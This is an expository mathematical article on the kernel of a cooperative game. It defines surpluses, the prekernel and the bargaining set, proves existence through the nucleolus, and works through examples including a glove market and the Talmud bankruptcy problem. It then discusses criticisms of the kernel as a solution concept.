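# The kernel of a cooperative game and its axiomatic justification

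## What is a cooperative game, and what does it mean to solve one?

The kernel is a rule for dividing what a group of people earn together. Morton Davis and Michael Maschler introduced it in 1965. A division satisfies the rule when no member has a stronger threat against another than the other has in return. The kernel is part of cooperative game theory, the branch of game theory in which players can form groups and make binding agreements.

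Non-cooperative game theory, the other branch, studies individual players who keep an agreement only if it is in their interest. It models who moves when and who knows what, and its predictions can change a lot with those details. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) explains that the cooperative approach tries to reach conclusions that do not depend on them. It starts from what each group of players could obtain and is used to work out what each player will, or should, end up with.

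### Players, coalitions and payoffs

A game has a finite set N = {1, ..., n} of players. Any non-empty subset of N is a coalition, and N itself is the grand coalition. In a cooperative game with transferable utility (a TU game), each coalition S has a worth v(S), which is the amount its members can earn together and share among themselves in any way they like. The empty set has worth 0. A single number is enough because players can transfer money, or something that works like money, to one another at a rate of one to one. Without such a medium, we need a set of possible payoff vectors for each coalition, and the game is called a game with non-transferable utility (an NTU game).

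Serrano notes that the model does not describe the actions that produce a coalition's worth, and that it assumes outsiders cannot stop the coalition from earning it. The model also treats each worth as a fixed number, as does the theory of the kernel discussed here. *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (Grabisch and Lorenzini, 2026) surveys models in which v(S) is a random variable.

Two three-player games serve as examples throughout. Game B comes from *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set* (Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura, 2019).

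| Coalition | Worth in game A | Worth in game B |
|---|---|---|
| any player alone | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 30 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 40 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 42 |

For brevity, v(12) stands for the worth of the coalition of players 1 and 2, and so on.

A payoff vector x = (x1, ..., xn) lists what each player receives, and x(S) is the total the members of S receive. The vector x is a preimputation if x(N) = v(N), meaning that the players divide what the grand coalition earns. It is an imputation if each player i also gets at least v({i}), the amount i could earn alone. In game A, (8, −1, −1) is a preimputation because its entries add up to 6, but not an imputation, because players 2 and 3 would do better alone. The imputations of game A form a triangle with corners (6, 0, 0), (0, 6, 0) and (0, 0, 6).

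The excess of a coalition S at x is

e(S, x) = v(S) − x(S),

which is what S could gain by leaving x and going its own way. Grabisch and Lorenzini read it as a measure of the coalition's dissatisfaction. At the equal split (2, 2, 2) in game A, players 1 and 2 together get 4 and could earn 4, so their excess is 0. The excess of players 1 and 3 is −1 and that of players 2 and 3 is −2. A positive excess means that the coalition has something to complain about. (Some authors, Iñarra and colleagues among them, reverse the sign, so that a large number means a contented coalition.)

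### The core

The most natural requirement for a division is that no coalition can do better by itself. The core is the set of preimputations that satisfy this, meaning that x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S or, equivalently, that no excess is positive. The economist Francis Edgeworth had the idea in 1881, and Donald Gillies brought it into game theory in the 1950s.

In game A, the conditions on the pairs limit how much each player can get. Players 1 and 2 must together get at least 4 of the 6 units, so player 3 can get at most 2. Likewise, player 2 can get at most 3 and player 1 at most 4. Nobody may get less than 0. These limits reduce the triangle of imputations to a four-sided region with corners (4, 0, 2), (4, 2, 0), (3, 3, 0) and (1, 3, 2). The equal split is below the upper limits for players 1 and 2 and exactly at the upper limit for player 3. The core of game A therefore contains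 infinitely many divisions, and the core alone gives no reason to prefer one to another.

Game B has the opposite trouble. Its three pairs require

x1 + x2 ≥ 20, x1 + x3 ≥ 30, x2 + x3 ≥ 40.

Each player appears in two of these conditions, so adding all three gives 2(x1 + x2 + x3) ≥ 90. But the players have only 42 to divide, so the left side is at most 84, and the core is empty.

At any preimputation of game B, the excesses of the three pairs add up to 90 − 84 = 6, so at least one pair has an excess of 2 or more. Iñarra and colleagues start from the equal split (14, 14, 14), where the pair of players 2 and 3 has an excess of 12, and move 10 units from player 1 to player 3. At the resulting division, (4, 14, 24), every pair has an excess of exactly 2, so the largest excess of any pair is as small as possible.

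Even a simple game can have an empty core. In Serrano's example, three people divide one unit of money by majority vote, so any two of them can take it all. Whatever division somebody proposes, two of the three can improve on it. Serrano reads an empty core as a sign of strong instability, and it leaves the players without a division to agree on. This is one reason for wanting other rules, such as the kernel.

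### Kinds of games

Many theorems hold only for games of a certain kind, and four kinds come up again and again.

A game is superadditive if two coalitions with no member in common never lose by merging: v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

A game is zero-monotonic if a player who joins a coalition always adds at least what that player could earn alone, that is, if v(S ∪ {i}) ≥ v(S) + v({i}) for every coalition S and every player i outside S. Every superadditive game is zero-monotonic. With three players the two conditions are equivalent, because at least one of any two disjoint nonempty coalitions has only one member. With four or more players, superadditivity is stronger.

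A game is balanced if the grand coalition earns at least as much as any part-time arrangement of smaller coalitions. Formally, an arrangement assigns each coalition S a weight λ(S) ≥ 0 so that, for each player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. Serrano suggests thinking of λ(S) as the fraction of their time that the members devote to S. The game is balanced if, for every such choice of weights, the sum of λ(S)v(S) over all coalitions is at most v(N).

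A game is convex if v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for all coalitions S and T. Equivalently, a player who joins a coalition adds at least as much value as they would by joining any subset of it.

Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently proved in the 1960s that a TU game has a non-empty core exactly when it is balanced. If x is in the core, then v(S) ≤ x(S) for every S, so the weighted sum of the worths is at most the weighted sum of the x(S). Each player's payoff has total weight 1 in the second sum, so that sum equals x(N) = v(N), and the game is balanced. The converse needs the duality theory of linear programming. In a three-player game, it is enough to check weights of one half on each pair and the ways of splitting the players into separate coalitions. For game B, the half weights give (20 + 30 + 40)/2 = 45, which is more than 42, so game B is not balanced. For game A, they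 give 4.5, which is less than 6, and no split has a total worth above 4, so game A is balanced.

Both games are superadditive, so superadditivity does not guarantee a nonempty core. Neither game is convex. In game A, v(12) + v(13) = 7 is greater than v(123) + v(1) = 6, which convexity does not allow. Suppose the players arrive one at a time, and each takes what he adds to those already there. Grabisch and Lorenzini recall that a game is convex exactly when every order of arrival leads to a division in the core. In game A, the order 1, 2, 3 leads to (0, 4, 2), which is outside the core because players 1 and 3 together get 2 but could earn 3 on their own.

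### Solutions, and ways to defend them

A solution is a rule that assigns to each game a set of payoff vectors. The set may contain many vectors, as the core of game A does, or one, or none. Authors differ on which vectors they allow. Meinhardt (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Computing the Nucleolus*, admits only preimputations. Béal, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *Axiomatic characterizations of the core without consistency*, also admit vectors that leave part of v(N) undivided, so they treat efficiency, the requirement that every vector in the solution divide all of v(N), as a property that a solution may lack.

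Serrano distinguishes several ways to argue for a solution. One is to defend it by its definition alone, which he finds especially natural for the core, because if people can freely form groups, one should expect a division that no group can improve on. Another is to describe a bargaining procedure that leads self-interested players to the solution. A third is to state general principles, called axioms, that a solution ought to satisfy, and work out which solutions satisfy them. The first argument for the Shapley value, which gives each player the average of what he adds over all orders of arrival, was of this third kind.

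An axiomatic characterisation is a theorem stating that, on a given class of games, exactly one solution satisfies a given set of axioms. Its proof must show that this solution satisfies the axioms and that no other solution satisfies them all.

Béal and colleagues provide an example that is easy to state. On the class of convex games with a fixed set of players, the core is the only solution that satisfies five axioms:

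- Efficiency: the players divide exactly v(N).
- Individual rationality: nobody gets less than he could earn alone.
- The null-player property: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, its solution consists of all sums of a payoff vector from the one and a payoff vector from the other.
- Unanimity: if one unit is available, and only to coalitions that include all of a certain group T, then giving the whole unit to any one member of T is among the allowed divisions.

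They also check that none of the five axioms is redundant by finding, for each one, another solution that violates it and satisfies the other four. The Shapley value, for instance, satisfies every axiom except unanimity. With three or more players, the rule that accepts every imputation satisfies every axiom except the null-player property.

Given such a theorem, anyone who accepts all the axioms for that class of games has to accept the rule, and anyone who rejects the rule has to reject at least one axiom. Thomson (2023), in *Characterizations and Impossibilities*, argues that the main point of axiomatic work is to learn what axioms imply in various combinations and where they conflict, rather than to justify rules in this way. The two views are compatible, but Thomson's is a useful caution against starting with a favourite rule and then looking for axioms that fit it.

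### Why the class of games matters

A characterisation names a class of games as well as a list of axioms, and changing the class can break it.

One problem is that the solution can stop satisfying an axiom when the class of games grows. For example, non-emptiness requires a solution to assign at least one payoff vector to every game in the class. The core satisfies this axiom on balanced games but violates it on any class that includes a game like B.

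Additivity is less obvious, and game A shows that the core violates it. Suppose we add to game A the game in which the grand coalition earns 1 and all other coalitions earn 0. The sum differs from game A only in that v(123) is now 7. The vector (0, 4, 3) is in its core, since the pairs get 4, 3 and 7 and their worths are 4, 3 and 2. But this vector is not a sum of core vectors of the two games. In the core of game A, players 2 and 3 get at most 3 and 2, so player 1 gets at least 1. In the core of the added game every player gets at least 0, so any sum of core vectors gives player 1 at least 1.

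A game is totally positive if it is a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by a non-negative number. Béal and colleagues prove that, on any class containing all totally positive games, the core is additive only if every game in the class is convex. They therefore have to change the axioms for balanced games. They add non-emptiness and require additivity only for totally positive games. For other games, they require that sums of solution vectors belong to the solution of the summed game, which may also contain other vectors.

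The class can also be too small. An axiom such as additivity compares games, so it rules out few solutions if the class has few games to compare. Béal and colleagues take the totally positive games with three players and add one more convex game, in which players 1, 2 and 3 earn 0, 1 and 2 alone; the pairs 12, 13 and 23 earn 2, 3 and 4; and all three players together earn 5. The core of the added game is a filled triangle. A rule that keeps only the three sides of this triangle, and agrees with the core on all the other games, satisfies all five axioms. The core is therefore no longer the only solution on this class that satisfies them.

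An older list of axioms for balanced games comes from the game theorist Bezalel Peleg, whose work in the 1980s started the axiomatic study of the core. Albizuri and Sudhölter (2014), in *On the Core of Games with Communication Structures*, give the axioms as non-emptiness, individual rationality, the weaker form of additivity just described, and consistency, which relates a game to smaller games among some of its players. Meinhardt lists only the last three. But non-emptiness is needed, because the rule that assigns the empty set to every game satisfies the other three, as it never selects a payoff vector that could violate them.

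Since consistency involves games with different sets of players, the number of potential players also matters. Albizuri and Sudhölter report that three are enough for Peleg's theorem on ordinary balanced games. For games in which only players connected by communication links can cooperate, they report that the extended theorem fails unless there are infinitely many potential players.

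## What is the kernel, and does it always contain a payoff?

The core of game A contains infinitely many divisions, and the core of game B contains none. The kernel contains exactly one division in each game: (3, 2, 1) in game A and (4, 14, 24) in game B. We find these divisions by comparing the players two at a time and working out how well each could do without the other.

### Surpluses and the prekernel

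Take two players k and l and a payoff vector x. Player k might leave with any coalition that contains k and not l. Suppose that k pays the other members of this coalition what they get at x, so that they lose nothing by coming along, and keeps the rest. Compared with staying at x, player k then gains exactly the excess of the coalition. The surplus of k against l is the most that k can gain in this way:

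s_kl(x) = max {v(S) − x(S) : S contains k and not l}.

The coalition may be k alone. If the surplus is negative, it measures the smallest loss that k would suffer by breaking with l.

The prekernel is the set of preimputations at which s_kl(x) = s_lk(x) for every pair of players. With two players, the only coalition that contains one player but not the other is that player alone, so the condition is v(1) − x1 = v(2) − x2. Each player then gets what he could earn alone plus half of what cooperation adds.

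With three players, each surplus is the larger of two excesses. The table lists them for both games.

| Surplus | Coalitions | Excesses in game A at (3, 2, 1) | Excesses in game B at (4, 14, 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s_12 | 1; 13 | −3; −1 | −4; 2 |
| s_21 | 2; 23 | −2; −1 | −14; 2 |
| s_13 | 1; 12 | −3; −1 | −4; 2 |
| s_31 | 3; 23 | −1; −1 | −24; 2 |
| s_23 | 2; 12 | −2; −1 | −14; 2 |
| s_32 | 3; 13 | −1; −1 | −24; 2 |

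All six surpluses are −1 in game A, so a player who breaks with another loses at least 1. In game B they are all 2, so every player could gain 2 by dropping one of the others, and the dropped player could gain 2 in return. This balance doesn't guarantee that anyone stays, but no division of game B can, because its core is empty.

### From the prekernel to the kernel

Nothing in this definition stops a player from getting less than he could earn alone. Take a game C with v(12) = 10, v(123) = 2 and every other worth equal to 0, so that players 1 and 2 earn far more without player 3 than with him. At (3, 3, −4), the coalition 12 has excess 10 − 6 = 4, player 3 alone has excess 0 − (−4) = 4, the coalitions 13 and 23 have excess 1, and players 1 and 2 alone have excess −3. Therefore

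- s_12 = s_21 = 1,
- s_13 = s_31 = 4,
- s_23 = s_32 = 4,

and the payoff vector is in the prekernel. Player 3 pays 4 for membership of a group that he could leave at no cost.

Davis and Maschler (1965), in *The kernel of a cooperative game*, defined the kernel so that this cannot happen. An imputation x is in the kernel if, for all players k and l,

s_kl(x) ≤ s_lk(x) or x_l = v({l}).

If k has the larger surplus, k can press l to hand over part of l's payoff. But if l gets only what he could earn alone, he has nothing to lose by refusing. In game C the kernel consists of (1, 1, 0). Players 1 and 2 have equal surpluses of −1 against each other. Although s_13 = 8 and s_31 = 0, player 3 can refuse player 1 because he already gets exactly v({3}) = 0.

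Maschler and Peleg (1966), in *A Characterization, Existence Proof and Dimension Bounds for the Kernel*, call player k more desirable than player l if k adds at least as much as l to every coalition that contains neither of them. They prove that k then gets at least as much as l at every payoff in the kernel. In any coalition that contains l but not k, replacing l with k leaves the coalition earning at least as much, so s_kl ≥ s_lk + x_l − x_k. If l got more than k, then k would have the larger surplus, and the kernel would require x_l = v({l}). But v({l}) ≤ v({k}) ≤ x_k, which contradicts x_l > x_k. It follows that two players with equal contributions get equal payoffs.

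Iñarra and colleagues call the prekernel the "kernel" and regard the prekernel as the true solution concept. They add that the difference often does not matter in economic applications. The general reason is that the two coincide on all zero-monotonic games, and so on all superadditive ones (Maschler, Peleg and Shapley, 1977, *Geometric Properties of the Kernel, Nucleolus, and Related Solution Concepts*). Games A and B are zero-monotonic, but Game C is not, because v(123) = 2 is less than v(12) + v(3) = 10.

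The proof has to show that the prekernel and the kernel each contain the other. Suppose first that a payoff x is in the prekernel of a zero-monotonic game but gives some player i less than v({i}). Adding i to a coalition raises the coalition's worth by at least v({i}) and its total payoff by less, so its excess rises. The grand coalition has excess 0, so the coalition of everyone except i has negative excess, while i alone has positive excess. Among coalitions other than the grand coalition, every one with the largest excess therefore contains i. Take one of them and a player j outside it. Then s_ij equals the largest excess and s_ji is smaller, which contradicts x being in the prekernel. Every prekernel payoff is therefore an imputation, and since its surpluses are equal, it is in the kernel.

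Now suppose that x is in the kernel and that s_kl > s_lk for some pair of players k and l. Then x_l = v({l}), so the coalition {l} has excess 0. Hence s_lk ≥ 0 and s_kl > 0. Let S be a coalition that contains k but not l and has excess s_kl.

1. Some player j outside S gets more than v({j}). Otherwise we could add all the outsiders to S, one at a time, without lowering the excess, and the grand coalition would end up with a positive excess.
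2. Since S contains k and not j, s_kj is at least s_kl. Player j gets more than he could earn alone, so the kernel condition makes s_jk at least as large as s_kj.
3. Hence some coalition R with j and without k has an excess of at least s_kl. If l is not in R, he can join without lowering its excess. Either way, s_lk is at least s_kl, which contradicts the assumption.

### The bargaining set

Davis and Maschler introduced the kernel to study bargaining sets, rather than as a rule for dividing payoffs. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had introduced several bargaining sets in the early 1960s, and Maschler and Peleg recount that the search for existence theorems about one of them led Davis and Maschler to construct the kernel as a subset. *The Least Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Sets of Large Games* likewise describes the kernel as originally an auxiliary concept for understanding the properties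 of the bargaining set. Davis and Maschler also allowed the players to split into several coalitions that each divide their own worth, in which case the kernel condition applies only to pairs in the same coalition. From here on, as before, all players form the grand coalition.

The bargaining set formalises an argument between two players over an imputation x. *The Kernel and Bargaining Set for Convex Games* (Maschler, Peleg and Shapley, 1967) defines it as follows.

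- An objection of k against l is a coalition C that contains k and not l, together with a division y of v(C) that gives every member of C more than x does.
- A counterobjection is a coalition D that contains l and not k, together with a division z of v(D). It gives each member of D who also belongs to C at least as much as y does, and each other member at least as much as x does.

An imputation belongs to the bargaining set if every objection has a counterobjection. This means that whenever player k objects against player l, l can protect his payoff without k, even if he has to match k's offers to their common partners.

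Game B illustrates both outcomes. At the equal split (14, 14, 14), player 2 can object against player 1 by forming a coalition with player 3 and dividing their 40 units equally. To counter, player 1 would need to offer player 3 20 of the 30 units they earn together, which would leave player 1 with 10, less than the 14 he is defending. The equal split is therefore not in the bargaining set. At (4, 14, 24), if player 2 objects by offering 25 to player 3 and keeping 15, player 1 can counter by matching the 25 and keeping 5, which is more than his 4.

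The bargaining set contains the core because no player can object to a core payoff x. An objection through a coalition C would have to give the members of C more than x(C) in total, but C earns at most x(C).

The bargaining set also contains the kernel. Suppose that x is in the kernel and that k objects against l with the coalition C and the division y. If x_l = v({l}), player l has a counterobjection because he can earn his present payoff alone. Otherwise s_lk ≥ s_kl, so there is a coalition D with l and without k whose excess is at least that of C. The excess of C is the sum of the gains that y gives its members, including k. So l can counterobject with D, which can give its members their payoffs at x and match every gain that k has promised to any of them. Something is left over, because D does not have to match k's own gain.

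The kernel comes from a cruder form of the same kind of argument. The lecture slides *Cooperative game theory* (Černý, 2023) define it through objections that name a coalition but no division. Player k may object to player l with any coalition that excludes l, provided that l gets more than v({l}), and l may counter with any coalition that excludes k and has at least as large an excess. Maschler and Peleg found the kernel easier to handle and compute than the bargaining set.

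### Why there is always a payoff

The bargaining set contains the kernel, so if the kernel is nonempty, the bargaining set is too. Davis and Maschler proved that the kernel is nonempty with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, according to which every continuous map from a triangle, or its higher-dimensional counterpart, into itself leaves some point fixed. A more elementary proof uses the prenucleolus. David Schmeidler introduced its counterpart among imputations, the nucleolus, in 1969.

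For each preimputation x, we list the excesses of all coalitions other than N from largest to smallest. Of two preimputations, we prefer the one with the smaller entry at the first place where their lists differ. The prenucleolus is the preimputation to which no other is preferred. To show that it exists, we fix any preimputation and let m be its largest excess. We need only consider preimputations whose excesses are all at most m. At each of these, every player i gets at least v({i}) − m, and the total is fixed, so the payoffs are bounded. A continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a minimum, so we can minimise the largest excess, then minimise the second largest among the minimisers, and so on. This process ends because there are finitely many coalitions. It leaves a single point, because the midpoint of two different minimisers would have a better list than either.

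The remaining step is to show that the prenucleolus lies in the prekernel. Airiau, in *The nucleolus and the Kernel*, gives the argument in detail for the kernel, and the version for the prekernel is slightly simpler. Suppose that s_kl(x) > s_lk(x), and transfer a small amount ε from l to k, less than the difference between the two surpluses. The excesses change as follows:

- Coalitions with both players or neither keep their excess.
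- Coalitions with k and without l lose ε. Their excess was at most s_kl, so it is now below s_kl.
- Coalitions with l and without k gain ε. Their excess was at most s_lk, so it is still below s_kl.

Every entry above s_kl in the ordered list therefore stays the same, and fewer coalitions have an excess of exactly s_kl. The new list is better, so x was not the prenucleolus. At the prenucleolus, s_kl = s_lk for every pair of players k and l, so the prekernel of every TU game contains at least one payoff.

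The move from the equal split to (4, 14, 24) in game B is a transfer of this kind. At the equal split, s_31 = 12 and s_13 = −8, so player 1 transfers half the difference, 10 units, to player 3. The ordered list improves from (12, 2, −8, −14, −14, −14) to (2, 2, 2, −4, −14, −24). One transfer is rarely enough in larger games, but Richard Stearns showed in 1968 that suitable sequences of transfers converge to a payoff in the kernel.

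For the kernel, we choose the imputation with the best list, which is the nucleolus. If s_kl > s_lk and l gets more than v({l}), a small enough transfer from l to k gives another imputation with a better list. So at the nucleolus, s_kl can exceed s_lk only if l gets exactly v({l}), which the kernel allows. The proof needs an imputation to exist, so v(N) must be at least the sum of what the players earn alone. If two players can each earn 1 alone and only 1 together, there are no imputations and the kernel is empty, although the prekernel contains (½, ½).

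The kernel also intersects the core whenever the core is not empty. In that case some imputation has no positive excess, so the nucleolus, which makes the largest excess as small as possible, has none either. The nucleolus therefore belongs to both the core and the kernel. Maschler and Peleg proved the intersection result before Schmeidler defined the nucleolus, and they called it quite surprising because they saw no obvious connection between the ideas behind the two sets. They also note that the kernel can contain points outside a non-empty core.

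Their own existence proof is purely algebraic. It starts from an imputation that makes the largest excess as small as possible and has as few coalitions as possible with that excess, then uses transfers to rule out unequal surpluses among those coalitions. It repeats this step for coalitions with smaller excesses. Because the proof involves only linear inequalities, it also shows that a game whose coalition worths are rational has a kernel payoff with rational entries.

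Iñarra and colleagues mention another way to prove existence, using a lemma that Bronisław Knaster, Kazimierz Kuratowski and Stefan Mazurkiewicz proved in 1929. Player k outweighs player l at an imputation if s_kl > s_lk and l gets more than v({l}). The kernel consists of the imputations at which no player outweighs another.

Outweighing is transitive. Suppose that k outweighs l and l outweighs m, and consider the coalitions with the largest excess among those that contain some but not all of the three. None of them contains l without k, since s_lk would then be at least s_kl, and for the same reason none contains m without l. So they all contain k and not m, which gives s_km > s_mk.

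It follows that in any group of players at least one outweighs nobody else in the group. Let F_i be the set of imputations at which player i outweighs nobody. For any group T, consider the imputations at which everyone outside T gets only what he could earn alone. Nobody can outweigh these outsiders, so at each such imputation some member of T outweighs nobody at all. The sets F_i for the members of T therefore cover these imputations. Since the sets F_i are closed, the lemma implies that they all have a point in common. No player outweighs another at that point, so it is in the kernel.

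### How large the kernel can be

Maschler and Peleg show that the kernel of a game with up to three players is a single point. With four players this can fail. Suppose that players 1 and 2 each own a left glove, players 3 and 4 each own a right glove, and a pair of gloves is worth 1. A coalition earns 1 for each complete pair it can put together, and all four players earn 2. Consider the payoff vector

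(a, a, 1 − a, 1 − a), with a between 0 and 1.

A coalition of one left and one right glove earns 1 and gets 1, so its excess is 0. A single player, or two players with the same kind of glove, earns nothing and has an excess of 0 or less. Three players earn 1 and get either 1 + a or 2 − a, so their excess is also 0 or less. For any two players k and l, some mixed pair contains k but not l, so all surpluses are 0 and the vector is in the kernel for every a between 0 and 1.

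There are no other kernel payoffs, because players with the same kind of glove contribute the same and so get the same, and the four payoffs must add up to 2. The kernel is therefore the segment from (0, 0, 1, 1), where the right-glove owners take everything, to (1, 1, 0, 0), where they get nothing. The core is the same segment, and the nucleolus is its midpoint, where everyone gets ½.

*The Kernel of the General Sum Four Person Game* (1966) proves that the kernel of a four-player game is always a line segment or a single point. For any number of players, Maschler and Peleg describe the kernel as a finite union of closed convex polyhedra. The number of candidate polyhedra grows enormously with the number of players, but in their calculations for many four- and five-player games, they never found a kernel made of more than four.

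They also work out exactly how large the dimension of the kernel can be. For n players the maximum is

n − 2 − [log₂(n − ½)],

where the square brackets mean rounding down. This equals n − 1 minus the logarithm of n to base 2, rounded up. The imputations have dimension n − 1 at most, so the kernel condition removes only about log₂ n dimensions in the worst case. With five players the maximum is still 1. With eight it is 4 out of 7, and with sixteen it is 11 out of 15.

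Maschler and Peleg show that the bound is sharp with a construction that also makes the logarithm easier to understand. For eight players they use three ways of dividing everyone into two groups of four:

- 1234 and 5678,
- 1256 and 3478,
- 1357 and 2468.

Any two players are on opposite sides in at least one of these divisions. Suppose that a coalition earns 4 if it contains one of the six groups, that all eight players earn 8, and that every other coalition earns nothing. In any imputation that gives each of the six groups exactly 4, the groups all have excess 0 and no coalition has a positive excess. For any players k and l, one of the groups contains k and not l, and its complement contains l and not k, so both surpluses are 0 and the imputation is in the kernel.

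Four independent equations restrict these payoffs, one for the total and one for each division, which leaves 8 − 4 = 4 dimensions. The kernel contains both the equal split, in which everyone gets 1, and the payoff vector in which players 1, 4, 6 and 7 get 2 each and the others get nothing. In general, separating every pair among n players takes about log₂ n divisions into two groups, and each division removes one dimension. The glove market has the same structure. Its four mixed pairs form two divisions, 13 against 24 and 14 against 23, which separate every pair of players and leave a kernel of dimension 4 − 3 = 1.

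### Games whose kernel is a single point

The kernel gives a definite answer on some important classes of games, of which the convex games are the best known. In their 1967 memorandum, Maschler and colleagues prove that the kernel of a convex game lies inside the core and away from its relative boundary. The first part of the proof rests on an inequality that follows directly from convexity: for any coalitions S and T,

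e(S, x) + e(T, x) ≤ e(S ∪ T, x) + e(S ∩ T, x).

Let x be in the kernel and let m be the largest excess of any coalition other than N. If S and T have excess m, their union is not N, and their intersection is not empty, then the inequality implies that the union and intersection also have excess m. The kernel condition implies that if some coalition with excess m contains k and not l, another such coalition contains l and not k. So every player belongs to some, but not all, of the coalitions with excess m.

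Repeatedly taking unions and intersections therefore leads to two coalitions with excess m that either are disjoint or together include everyone. If they are disjoint, 2m is at most the excess of their union, because the empty set has excess 0. The union's excess is at most m if the union is smaller than N, and 0 if it is N. In both cases m ≤ 0, so x is in the core. If the two coalitions together include everyone, the same reasoning applies to their intersection.

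The memorandum also contains a proof that the bargaining set of a convex game equals its core. In 1972 the same three authors published a stronger result about the kernel, that the kernel of a convex game consists of the nucleolus alone. So even if a convex game has a large core, the equal-surplus condition is satisfied at only one point in it. *On Bargaining Sets of Convex NTU Games* cites the 1972 result as support for the intuitive meaning of both the core and the bargaining set.

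Bankruptcy problems produce convex games. An estate is too small to cover all its debts, and a coalition of creditors earns whatever is left after everyone else has received their claims in full, or nothing if nothing is left. Iñarra and colleagues discuss an example from the Talmud that puzzled scholars for centuries. Three creditors claim 100, 200 and 300 from an estate of 200, and the Talmud awards them 50, 75 and 75. In the corresponding game, creditors 2 and 3 together earn 100, all three earn 200, and every other coalition earns nothing. At (50, 75, 75), creditor 1 alone has excess −50, as do creditors 2 and 3 together, while creditors 2 and 3 each have excess −75 alone. Hence

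- s_12 = s_21 = −50,
- s_13 = s_31 = −50,
- s_23 = s_32 = −75.

The Talmud's division is the kernel of the game. Aumann and Maschler proved in 1985 that the nucleolus extends the Talmud's principle for two claimants to all problems of this kind. The example also shows that the surpluses, though equal within each pair, can differ from one pair to another.

Several other classes share this property:

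- Veto-rich games, in which no coalition earns anything without one particular player. Iñarra and colleagues credit the result to Javier Arin and Vincent Feltkamp.
- Games in which the players are the nodes of a tree and a coalition earns the sum of what its connected parts earn. This result is due to Jos Potters and Hans Reijnierse.
- Certain games on networks in which different players own the arcs. *On Some Network Flow Games* contains a proof for networks formed from directed trees.

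In *On the Single-Valuedness of the Pre-Kernel*, Meinhardt (2015) extends the result beyond convex games to zero-monotonic almost-convex games. For average-convex games, which also generalise convex games, he reports only some evidence that the kernel and the nucleolus coincide.

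## Why is the kernel harder to defend than the core?

The core is easy to defend because no group of players can do better by leaving. The kernel has no equally simple defense. At a division outside the kernel, some player has a larger surplus against another than the other has against them, but it is not clear that either of them will do anything about it.

The division (4, 1, 1) in game A is in the core, so no coalition gains by leaving. The kernel excludes it because player 2 has a stronger position than player 1. Players 2 and 3 can earn 2 together, which the division already gives them, so player 2 has a surplus of 0 against player 1. Player 1 would lose 2 by breaking with player 2. Yet player 2 gains nothing by leaving with player 3, so it is hard to see how player 2 could make player 1 give anything up.

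Davis and Maschler, who invented the kernel, had doubts about it themselves. They discussed its strengths and weaknesses as a predictor of real outcomes, and included an example in which the prediction "seems frustrating", along with other authors' opinions of it. A year later, Maschler and Peleg wrote that the intuitive arguments for expecting players to prefer kernel payoffs to the rest of the bargaining set were "not too convincing". They thought the kernel represents at most "a very restrictive type of negotiation", and valued it more for its mathematical properties, especially the way it reflects symmetries between the players.

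### Comparing one player's gain with another's

The best-known objection is that the kernel condition compares s_kl, a gain on player k's utility scale, with s_lk, a gain on player l's. Economists usually treat the unit of a person's utility as arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. On that view, equality between the two numbers has no meaning.

Suppose we record player 1's payoff in game A in half-units, so that his 3 becomes 6. The players can still reach exactly the same agreements, but player 1 would now lose 2 by breaking with player 2, who would still lose 1, so the two surpluses are no longer equal. Changing the units does not affect the core. To find out whether players 1 and 3 can both do better by leaving, we compare what each would get with what that player gets now, and never compare one player's payoff with the other's.

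The objection is nearly as old as the kernel. Maschler and Peleg wrote in 1966 that kernel payoffs reflect a balance of power among the players if the units of payoff are units of utility that we can compare between people. Serrano and Shimomura, in *Beyond Nash Bargaining Theory*, trace the later criticism to two widely read accounts, Maschler's 1992 survey *The bargaining set, kernel, and nucleolus* and the game theory textbook by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein. Both explain the kernel as a solution at which the players' surpluses against each other are equal. If that equality requires comparing utility between people, the kernel is of little use for predicting what they will do. Serrano and Shimomura consider the criticism unfair, but say it led theorists to see little point in extending the prekernel to games without transferable utility.

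The TU model already answers part of the objection, because players transfer payoff one to one, which fixes their units relative to each other. If we halve player 1's units and nobody else's, the coalition 12 can no longer divide its 4 units freely between its members, so the game is no longer a TU game. The kernel compares surpluses, which are amounts of money or of whatever the players use in its place, and not how well off people are overall. If player 1 brings an extra 10 units to every coalition he joins, his kernel payoff rises by 10 and nobody else's changes. But this only shows that the comparison is possible. A unit of money may matter far more to one player than to another, so one can still ask why equal amounts of money should count as equal threats.

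### Threats that nobody would carry out

Iñarra and colleagues mention only the objection about utility, but the definition of the surplus invites two others.

One reason is that the threats rely on coalitions that may never form. Maschler and colleagues describe the kernel in terms of what two players, with the support of their best allies, could separately impose on each other. At (3, 2, 1) in game A, player 1 threatens to leave player 2 and join player 3, while player 2 threatens to leave player 1 and join player 3. Player 3 can accept only one of these offers and has no reason to accept either, since each would give him the 1 he already gets. All three players end up cooperating, so neither of the coalitions that determined their payoffs forms.

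Another difficulty is that all the surpluses can be negative, as they are at (3, 2, 1). At a core payoff no excess is positive, so no surplus is either. The kernel of a convex game lies in the core, so in the games where the kernel's answers are clearest, nobody would gain by carrying out a threat. In the Talmud's bankruptcy example, creditor 1 gets 50 and would lose all of it by breaking with either of the others, which seems a strange thing to call a threat.

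### A payoff halfway along a range

Maschler and colleagues proved a geometric result that answers much of this for kernel payoffs in the core. It is in their 1977 paper on the geometry of the kernel, which appeared in a journal in 1979. If two players, k and l, transfer money between themselves while everyone else's payoff stays fixed, the divisions that remain in the core form a segment. The result, called the bisection property, is that at a kernel payoff in the core, every pair is at the midpoint of its segment.

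To prove this, suppose l gives k an amount t, starting from a core payoff x. Coalitions that contain l but not k lose t, so their excesses rise by t. All other excesses stay the same or fall. The payoff leaves the core when the largest of the rising excesses, which starts at s_lk(x), passes 0. So l can give k at most −s_lk(x) without leaving the core, and similarly k can give l at most −s_kl(x). These are the distances from x to the two ends of the range, so x is the midpoint exactly when the two surpluses are equal.

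Conversely, a core payoff that bisects the range of every pair is in the kernel. The kernel's exception for a player l who gets only v({l}) makes no difference in the core. The coalition {l} then has excess 0, and no surplus in the core is above 0, so l's surplus against any other player is already the largest possible.

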